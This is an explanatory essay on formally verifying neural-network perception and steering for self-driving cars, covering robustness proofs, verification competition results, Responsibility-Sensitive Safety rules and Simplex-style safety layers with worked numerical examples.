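A test drive, however long, samples only some of the images that a car's cameras could record. Formally verifying a perception or steering network means proving mathematically that it has a stated property for every image in a stated set, including images that nobody has tested. Tools can now compute many such proofs in seconds. The value of these proofs for road safety depends mainly on which images the set contains.

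### Robustness to small changes

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the verification problem in general form. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set A of acceptable outputs, and a tool tries to prove that the network's output lies in A for every input in X.

The most common property is robustness. Engineers take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and let every pixel value change by at most a small amount ε. If f_c is the network's score for the correct class c and f_k its score for another class k, the property is

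f_c(x) − f_k(x) > 0 for every k other than c and every x with |x_i − x₀,i| ≤ ε at each pixel i

A tool can prove this by computing a lower bound on the difference over the whole set. If the bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer. If the tool finds a permitted image that makes the difference negative, that image is a counterexample. Often the tool reaches its time limit before it can do either, which leaves the question open.

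### How a tool bounds the output

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is off and outputs zero when z is negative.

A network with two such units is enough to show how the tools work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y is never more than 3. The simplest method calculates an interval for each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This interval is too wide for the proof because it assumes both units can output 2 at once, which is impossible since one requires x₂ = 1 and the other requires x₂ = −1.

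Linear bounds keep track of this connection. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units by their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the proof succeeds. In a large network, a tool carries such lines through all the layers, a technique known as bound propagation. But the lines still lie above the true function, so they cannot prove that y is at most 2.5. For that, the tool has to split the problem into cases:

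| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear function, so its maximum is easy to find. The true maximum of y is 2.

Branch-and-bound combines splitting with bounds so that the tool can skip some cases. To prove that y is at most 2.5, the tool starts by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is off, y is the output of the second unit alone, which cannot exceed 2, so this case is proved. If the first unit is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the tool splits again. The proof takes three cases instead of four.

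In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) distinguish complete methods, which settle every question given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but can raise false alarms. Linear bounds alone are incomplete, since they would fail to prove the true statement "y is at most 2.5". Adding branch-and-bound makes them complete for ReLU networks.

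### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU network can imitate a logical formula, so a method that quickly verified every such network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method.

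This result concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. When ε is small, most units are either always on or always off across the permitted images, so the tool doesn't need to split on them. A larger ε permits more images and leaves more units undecided, which usually makes the proof harder.

The same 2017 paper introduced a tool and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 300 units each. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so it processes no images. Early proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 standard questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the fastest typically needed about two seconds.

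### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their tools each year on the same questions and hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results for several kinds of image network varied widely:

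| Network | Permitted change | Proofs | Counterexamples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | Bounded change to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign detector | Variation along two dimensions | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
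| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The small object detector is the closest to what a car needs. For each image it outputs 845 candidate boxes, and the tool must prove that at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. Most of these proofs took about two seconds. However, the detector is a simplified version of the well-known YOLOv2 design, with a much smaller network replacing the main part. Its developers also trained it on deliberately altered images, which makes a network more robust.

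Proofs are possible even for a network with as many parameters as VGG16. The winner proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties in under 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. It proved none of the properties of the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers, and usually found a counterexample within seconds. Two of these three classifiers correctly recognise more than 95% of German test signs. A classifier can therefore be accurate on ordinary images and still misclassify very slightly altered versions of most of them.

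Training a network to make proofs easier tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 66%. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, far less than the difference between sun and shade.

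A proof is also only as reliable as the program that computed it. In the main track, eight tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although an AI coding assistant wrote most of it over two months. A tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably go undetected on the vision transformer benchmark, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. One tool reported proofs for all 200 questions in that benchmark, in about a second each, while the winner reported 123. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

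Verification can be repeated faster than test driving. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that engineers have to repeat a proof only when the model changes. After a software update, a company may need millions of new test miles to restore its statistical evidence. At two seconds per image, it could repeat a million proofs in about 23 days on one machine, or in a few hours on a hundred, but it would first need a production network on which the tools work that fast.

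### Camera-based steering in fog and darkness

Some researchers have gone beyond tiny pixel changes and tried to verify driving in bad visibility. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear weather and the other also on fog, night and low sun. They kept the networks to between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units because proofs about larger ones would have taken more computation. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, so the networks controlled only the steering.

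At each of many positions along the road, the researchers rendered one image in clear conditions and one in, say, fog. They then defined a range of images between the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The set now has one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of independent pixel values. The tool divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and computed how far the steering could differ from its value in clear conditions.

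The car had 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane. The researchers calculated that a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds. A network passed if its average error along the road stayed below 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths. The main road had 133 positions, so testing just ten strengths at each would require 10¹³³ combinations. The proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

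On the highway, all six verdicts for fog, night and low sun matched what happened when the simulated car drove the route. The researchers had chosen the figure of 1.85 seconds using highway laps, which weakens this agreement as evidence. They used the same figure on the main road, where four of six verdicts matched. The other two were too cautious, because the tool could not certify the network trained in all conditions for fog or night, although that network stayed in its lane in both. The set included fog whose density varied from one position to the next, and certain patterns pushed the average error about 20% over the limit. CARLA's fog is equally dense along the whole road, so no lap could have tested those patterns.

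Ghalan and colleagues also report that verification found danger "between the test cases". For the network trained only in clear weather, the average error on the main road was within the limit in full-strength fog but slightly over it at 41% strength. In low sun, it was within the limit at full strength and nearly twice the limit at 60%. They say this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in these conditions. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain the departures. A large error in one bend may have caused them without pushing the average for the whole road over the limit. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths to see whether the predicted failures occur.

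### A proof about an image is not a proof about a scene

Even a very small ε permits an enormous number of images. If each value in a 52 × 52 pixel colour image may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, up to about 10³⁸⁷⁰ images are permitted. A robustness proof covers all of them, but they look the same to a person. If the original image shows a pedestrian beside a van, the proof does not cover the same pedestrian one step further on, or a road worker holding a stop sign. Engineers can repeat the proof for every image they have collected, but their collection contains few or no rare scenarios.

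People want proof that the car detects every pedestrian, but such a proof would require an exact description of all the images that contain one. Salay and Czarnecki's attempts to define a pedestrian in words show how far we are from such a description, and anyone who could write an exact rule for pixels could use it as the detector. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by using a person's label for one image as the correct answer. They establish whether a correct detection survives small changes to that image. If the detector missed a child in the original image, robustness would mean that it also misses the child after small changes.

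Making ε larger to include bad weather also adds unrelated images to the set. If every pixel may change by enough to turn day into night, the set includes images in which the pedestrian is painted over with the colour of the road. No detector could or should pass a test that includes such images. Ghalan and colleagues similarly object that a set large enough to contain a night scene also contains images that no camera could record.

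### Describing real changes mathematically

One reply is to build the set from semantic perturbations, which are physical changes such as a turn of the camera or thicker fog, instead of from independent changes to pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does this for views of flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. When a camera moves, a known formula gives the new position of every point on a flat surface, but the brightness at one pixel can still change in a complicated way. In the paper's example, as the camera turns through ten degrees, one pixel goes from black to white to grey as different parts of a sign pass over it.

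Durand and colleagues calculate the pixel's value at a number of camera angles and work out how fast it can change between them. This gives upper and lower limits on the value for every angle in the range, and a verification tool can carry these limits through the network. When they applied the method to networks from the competition, they found that the networks were systematically vulnerable to changes of viewpoint.

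Their formula assumes that nothing comes into view or disappears behind something else. If the camera only turns on the spot, this holds for objects of any shape. But when a car drives past a parked van, more of the pedestrian behind it comes into view, and the formula no longer applies.

How a camera movement is described to a verification tool matters as much as the size of the movement. One competition benchmark starts with real camera movements in a room but gives the tools only the highest and lowest value of each pixel, which leaves out how the pixels change together. The winning tool proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 17 mph covers in about a millionth of a second.

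Fog and rain have no such convenient formula. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard physical model of fog, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the steering network reacted much more strongly to the model than to the simulator's fog. The blends they used instead match the simulator at both ends of the range, but a half-strength blend may not affect a network in the same way as fog of half the density. They could not include rain because the simulator varies it randomly over time. Real photographs did not help either, because pictures of the same street in clear and bad weather came from separate drives and also differed in viewpoint and traffic.

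Another approach uses a second network to produce the images. In one benchmark from the competition, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tool then has only five inputs to consider when it tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winning tool found proofs for 8 of the 21 questions and counterexamples for 12. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also combines an image generator with verification, and reports safer steering than earlier methods in simulated landings and in lane following with simulated and physical vehicles. In each case the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on ordinary traffic may be unable to produce rare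 scenes.

### Certificates with a stated probability

Downing and Bultan (2023) argue in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* that requiring a yes-or-no proof is often too strict. Heavy enough rain will hide lane markings from any camera and from human drivers. A tool that gives only yes-or-no answers would therefore classify every network as unsafe in rain, even if one makes far fewer errors than another. They propose instead measuring the share of the permitted images on which the network is wrong.

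Counting exactly how many inputs in the set cause errors is even harder than finding a single counterexample, so tools for large networks usually estimate the share from random samples. Sampling works well for comparing two poor networks, but it cannot distinguish a network with no errors in the set from one with very few, which is the distinction that matters most for rare failures.

The same approach can cover a whole driving system in a simulator. Engineers can describe an emergency-braking scenario by a few settings, such as the speed of the car in front and how hard it brakes, and choose the settings at random. By the zero-failure formula, about 690 runs without a collision give 99.9% confidence that the system avoids a collision in at least 99% of cases. A more elaborate method trains a small network to predict from the settings how close the two cars will come. Engineers use random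 runs to estimate how wrong this prediction can be, and a verification tool then proves that the predicted gap is larger than the possible error for every combination of settings. The proof is exact for the small network, but it applies to the full driving system only with a stated probability.

Such certificates don't require access to the driving software's internals, so they work for systems far too large for bound propagation. Their weakness is that they depend on the settings engineers choose. The 99% applies to random draws from the engineers' list, not to real traffic, and the result doesn't account for hazards missing from that list. One collision in a hundred emergency stops would also be far too many, and a stricter limit requires proportionally more runs without a collision.

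### Perception contracts

Engineers can also leave pixels out of the proof. They assume that perception is accurate to within a stated limit, an assumption called a perception contract, and prove that the rest of the system is safe if the contract holds. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists work of this kind, including contracts by Astorga and colleagues (2023) and approximate models of perception by Hsieh and colleagues (2022). Researchers have applied the methods it lists mainly to runway landing and lane tracking.

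For example, suppose a car travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres a second, approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second and act 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian comes within the braking threshold. The car covers about 2.3 metres before the brakes act and 4.8 metres while braking, so it needs 7.1 metres to stop. If the contract limits the error in the reported distance to 1 metre, braking at a reported distance of 8.1 metres will always stop the car in time. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and holds for any perception network that meets the contract.

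The difficulty is showing that the network meets the contract. A missed pedestrian has no reported distance, so the contract fails in the most dangerous case. Engineers can measure how often it fails on labelled data, which is more practical than defining a pedestrian in pixels, but this takes as many examples as any other test for rare events. They also have to check errors over time, not only in single frames. If a detector misses one frame in a thousand at random, the car loses only a fraction of a second, but if the misses occur together while a child is stepping into the road, the car may not brake at all. Proofs about driving rules depend on a similar assumption about perception.

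## Driving rules and checkers built around the network

Engineers can put something simpler around the network and prove properties of that instead. It may be a rule for how closely the car can follow another, a checker that rejects dangerous paths, or a small obstacle detector without a neural network. Such proofs are short enough for a person to follow, and they still hold after engineers retrain the network. But they all depend on premises about what is on the road and how it is moving, and most of that information comes from the car's perception system.

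### The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of driving rules for this purpose is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived from the duty of care in tort law. That duty obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A stricter duty to avoid every crash would be impossible to meet, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the drivers around it from steering into it. RSS has five rules:

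1. Stay far enough behind the next car to be able to stop if it brakes.
2. When moving sideways, leave other drivers enough room to respond.
3. Do not insist on having priority. A car with a green light must still yield to a driver who is clearly running the red one.
4. Drive cautiously wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

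Each rule becomes a set of formulas. For the first, the minimum safe gap between a car and the one in front is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)}

where v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and a is the most it may accelerate during that delay. After the delay it brakes with a deceleration of at least b_r. The last symbol, b_f, is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

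The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

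The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The gap is safe at the start. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this response, so the cars do not touch, and the same argument applies from the next safe moment. In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. The limits cannot conflict because RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape a vehicle approaching from behind.

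*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof for cars following one another, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The researchers also compiled their proved model into code, with a method that preserves the proof, to compare the model with a simulated car. There is therefore little reason to doubt the mathematics of the car-following rule.

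### What RSS claims about blame

Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a crash only if he or she broke one of the rules. The claim is therefore that a car obeying RSS will not cause a crash, though it can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that nobody would collide if every road user obeyed the rules, a result they call "utopia". On real roads many people don't, so the weaker claim about blame is the one that matters for a robotaxi.

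Even that claim has gaps. Suppose a car follows another at the safe distance of 40.4 metres, and the front car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary car about 45 metres ahead of the rear car. The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop under the assumptions above, so it would hit the stationary car at about 13 m/s (29 mph) unless it could steer away or brake harder than 4 m/s². RSS assumes that the front car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. Without that assumption, the rear car would always have to leave room to stop for a hidden stationary car, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal motorway driving. They acknowledge that neither car in such a crash is clearly responsible.

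Observation delays also complicate RSS, which assigns blame by looking back to the moment when the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that once a model includes each car's delay in observing the other, that moment can differ between the two cars, and it is no longer obvious that it always exists.

The fourth rule covers the pedestrian behind the van. The car may assume that hidden people move no faster than some limit, and it must drive so that it can respond safely to anyone within that limit. If a child runs out faster, the situation counts as unreasonable under the rules and the car is not at fault.

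The car's safe speed therefore depends heavily on the limit assumed for the child's speed. Suppose the child starts 1.5 metres from the car's path, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, the child reaches the path in one second, and a car doing 9 mph can stop in that time. At a run of 3 m/s, the child takes half a second, and the car would have to be moving at less than 3 mph to stop in time. Few passengers would accept that speed beside every parked van, so someone has to decide how fast a child can reasonably be expected to run, because the calculation doesn't determine that limit.

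### When perception is wrong

The car must know the gap and both speeds to apply the formula. It measures its own speed well, but the gap and the other car's speed come from perception. If perception reports a gap of 40.4 metres when the true gap is 36.4, the car believes it is safe and keeps its distance. In the worst case the formula allows for, it would then hit the front car at 5.7 m/s (13 mph). Other errors shift the required gap itself:

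| Error | Gap the car keeps | Gap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 40.4 m |
| Front car's speed reported as 20 m/s instead of 18 | 40.4 m | 45.1 m |
| Front car's hardest braking estimated as 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 15.4 m | 40.4 m |
| Stationary car reported as moving at 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 65.4 m |
| Front car missed | none | 40.4 m |

The third error is underestimating another car's grip on the road. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that uses a learned model to estimate the road friction of the car in front. Underestimating this friction is dangerous because it makes the front car's braking distance look longer and the required gap shorter. A cautious engineer might easily get this backwards, since it is safe to underestimate the friction under one's own tyres.

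Weast, who worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, defends RSS in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020). He says a car can add some distance to its calculations in case the sensors are slightly off. In the example, an extra 5 metres would cover either the error of 4 metres in the gap or the error of 2 m/s in the front car's speed. Weast also argues that a sensing failure should count only if it changes what the rules require of the car. Missing an object 50 metres to the side of the road is harmless, and losing a detection for one frame in 60 usually is too. This is a more sensible way to score a detector than treating all errors alike, but it doesn't make the relevant errors rarer. Adding distance also doesn't help when perception misses a car or pedestrian altogether.

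Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rules fail after a miss of this kind. They propose building three separate sensing systems and using the majority result. This reduces the testing needed from about a billion hours of driving to about 100,000, provided that the systems rarely fail together.

False detections can also be dangerous. Weast writes that needless braking for a nonexistent object won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but many don't. The 2017 paper itself notes that motorway drivers often follow much more closely than a stopping distance, and it counts hard braking for a "ghost" at high speed as a safety problem.

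### Choosing the parameters

A car can measure some of the quantities in the formula, but it has to assume how hard it and the car in front can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, examines these assumptions. Better tyres, upgraded brakes and a driver's leg strength can make the front car stop faster than expected. Overheated brakes, worn tread, a puddle or a downhill slope can make the rear car stop more slowly. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind it, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

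They calculated the safe gap at 25 m/s (56 mph) for different assumptions, giving braking as a multiple of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²):

| Own braking is at least | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Up to 0.7 g | Up to 1 g | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g (ice) | 621 m | 682 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3 g | 26 m | 86 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 2 m | 27 m | 41 m | 72 m |

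A car that had to be safe in all of these conditions would need to stay more than 700 metres behind the next vehicle, even on a dry summer day. If the safety proof instead assumes good conditions, it doesn't apply when there is a patch of ice on the road.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the original formula gives the wrong answer, and they corrected the formula for it. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. Suppose the braking values in the first example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car keeps accelerating for half a second while the front car slows down, so the cars need a gap of 1.9 metres to avoid touching.

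They address the wider problem by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small ones, such as a dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph or a hill with patches of ice, and proving the car safe in each. The proofs stay exact, and all the uncertainty lies in whether the car recognises which domain it is in. A forecast of frost or a ball rolling into the street could make the car switch to more cautious settings. But if the car fails to notice black ice, it will rely on a valid proof for different road conditions.

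Supporters of RSS reply that any driver has to make such assumptions. Without an assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Weast argues that assumptions need only be "reasonable and foreseeable", because people do not leave room for the car in front to brake like a racing car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which could differ by country and weather. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up from Mobileye, argues that the rules can work without reducing traffic flow.

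In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues propose setting the RSS parameters from recordings of human driving, which should make the car behave in a way other drivers find normal. But the recordings contain mostly ordinary braking, and the braking parameter matters most when somebody brakes harder than almost anyone in the data. The calibration therefore has the same shortage of rare cases as a training set.

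Engineers can reduce the harm from a wrong parameter by keeping some braking in reserve. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, defines b_r as the hardest comfortable braking instead of the hardest possible. In the first example, a car with b_r = 4 m/s² that can brake at 8 m/s² would need 37.8 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 65.4. This reserve requires a longer gap in normal traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, calls the RSS distances "intentionally conservative" and replaces them with the physical limit for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as they can, which is zero when two cars have equal speeds and equal brakes.

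### Simplex and Perception Simplex

RSS limits the car's movements but relies on perception to find other road users. Another line of work tries to reduce that reliance, starting from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems such as those that stabilise aircraft. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. When the system approaches an unsafe state, switching logic must hand control to the simple controller early enough for it to recover.

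In an aircraft, the simple controller can do the whole job, only less well. No existing simple, provable program can drive a car through a city, and *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) notes that building a full backup driver would mean nearly duplicating the original software. Its backup therefore only has to bring the car to a safe state. It has to detect obstacles but not classify them, because the car can avoid a collision without knowing whether the thing ahead is a pedestrian or a dustbin. A neural network usually detects and classifies at once, so confusion about an object's class can cause it to miss the object.

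Perception Simplex, by the same research group, puts this into practice with a conventional lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring laser points into objects. The group proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle has to be taller to be sure of detection farther away. The car also has a maximum safe speed, at which it can still stop within the guaranteed detection distance. If the network's planned driving ignores an obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found, the safety layer overrides it and stops the car.

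With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee would cover a child 1.2 metres tall at up to 50 metres and a box half a metre tall at up to 15 metres. If the brakes act after 0.3 seconds and slow the car by 6 m/s every second, the maximum safe speed is 51 mph for the child, 26 mph for the box, and 14 mph for a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high. Engineers therefore have to choose the smallest obstacle the guarantee will cover, and every car will drive more slowly if they choose a small one.

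The lidar algorithm improves on a perception contract, which only assumes that the network's errors stay within a limit. The algorithm has no learned parts, so it detects a pedestrian in unusual clothing as easily as any other object of the same height. But its only response is to stop, and it has no information about lanes, so it also stops for objects beside the car's path.

### Synergistic Simplex

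*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid these needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it first sends the obstacles' positions to the network's planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

The resulting action is provably always safe if three conditions hold. The check must never approve an unsafe action. From every state the car is allowed to reach, the safety layer must have a safe action that leads to another such state. The safety layer must also be working within its stated limits. The car only carries out a plan that has passed the check or the safety layer's own safe action, so the proof takes a few lines, and the difficulty lies in meeting the conditions.

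Information also flows from the network to the safety layer, which safety engineers normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer may use an output of the network, such as the position of the lanes, if that output and the obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The original guarantee then still holds when the obstacle detector fails, provided the lane detection is correct. The safety layer must not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as the output of an earlier processing step, because a fault there could disable both layers.

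They tested the design in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove each scene ten times:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Crashed in all 10 runs | Completed the route in all 10 runs |
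| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 runs | Completed 1 of 10, with no crashes |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 runs | Completed 7 of 10, with no crashes |

Lane information let the car ease off the accelerator in most runs instead of making an emergency stop. TransFuser++ could not accept the safety layer's requests for a new plan, so the researchers tested those requests in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and completed 29 of 39 runs.

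These results are encouraging, but they come from a few dozen runs in good weather on roads without traffic. The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways, but it does not cover a child stepping out from behind a van.

The premise about lanes is also weaker than it looks. In TransFuser++, the same network detects lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so low sun or an unfamiliar road layout could degrade both outputs even though neither feeds into the other. If the network misses an obstacle and also places the lane wrongly, the safety layer may release the accelerator when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues say that faulty lane detection introduces no new kinds of failure compared with Perception Simplex, but their formulas give a higher risk when both functions fail. If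 every fault had an even chance of spreading from one component to the next, the probability of system failure in that case would be 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with the network alone.

### Checkers in real cars

Companies that put checkers on the road have published much less about them than these researchers have. One exception is *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Toyota's self-driving division. The team trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based layer that checks whether the car can physically follow each planned path, whether the path breaks traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping the current speed or making an emergency stop, and picks the safe one closest to the original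 plan.

In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and near misses from 74.5 to 45.0. Hard, uncomfortable braking dropped by 92%, but the car fell well behind the human driver's pace 29.5% more often. Additional training data had reduced collisions only slowly, so more data of the same kind probably would not have matched the reduction from this fairly simple layer.

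One collision every 217 miles is still far too many, although the count includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road edge. More importantly, the test could not reveal failures of perception, because the simulated scenes came from recordings of what a car's perception system had detected. If that system missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian was absent from the simulation, so the planner and checker could not respond and no collision could be counted. The 95% reduction shows how well the layer corrects bad plans when the car has detected what is around it.

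Waymo's robotaxis also carry a checker. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a 2026 Waymo post, describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The post says the layer is AI-based and that its techniques include reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The limits may well be fixed, but if learned components decide whether a path violates them, the layer as a whole has no proof like the one for RSS.

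It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo explained in its earlier account of its technology that its main model produces the car's planned paths and also "signals for trajectory validation", and that the model's list of objects can be used to validate the paths. A layer that relies on those objects can reject a path through a pedestrian the model has detected, but not through one it has missed. To catch the missed pedestrian, the layer would have to process the sensor data itself, and neither post describes it doing that. The posts also give no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so needlessly or how many dangerous paths it lets through. Waymo's crash record covers the whole system, and nobody can isolate the layer's contribution from it.

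Nvidia, which supplies driving software to carmakers, runs a learned end-to-end driver in parallel with a conventional rule-based stack. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a January 2026 speech that an evaluator lets the learned driver act when it is confident that the situation is safe and otherwise hands over to the rule-based stack. This design resembles Simplex, with a complete second driver as the backup. The switch is likely to be its weak point. Neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, so the evaluator may leave the learned driver in charge when it should not. A convincing test would have to measure how often the evaluator makes that mistake, which a demonstration drive cannot do.

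### Do hand-written layers hold the car back?

Developers of end-to-end models, such as Tesla and the British company Wayve, argue that hand-written code limits how well a car can drive. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example in 2025 of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by briefly entering the oncoming lane. A human driver weighs the size of the puddle against how far ahead the road is clear. Programmers would struggle to write down such trade-offs for every situation, but a network can learn them from examples. Wayve adds that a learned model can drive in a new city without engineers rewriting rules for the local roads.

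Part of this argument is well supported. Vitelli and colleagues, who built a rule-based layer themselves, report that engineers of conventional planners have to add or retune rules for each new situation, which is expensive and works poorly in new places. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models and now prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters. The experiments also show that safety layers can make a car too cautious. With Perception Simplex, the car completed only one in ten routes past a harmless obstacle.

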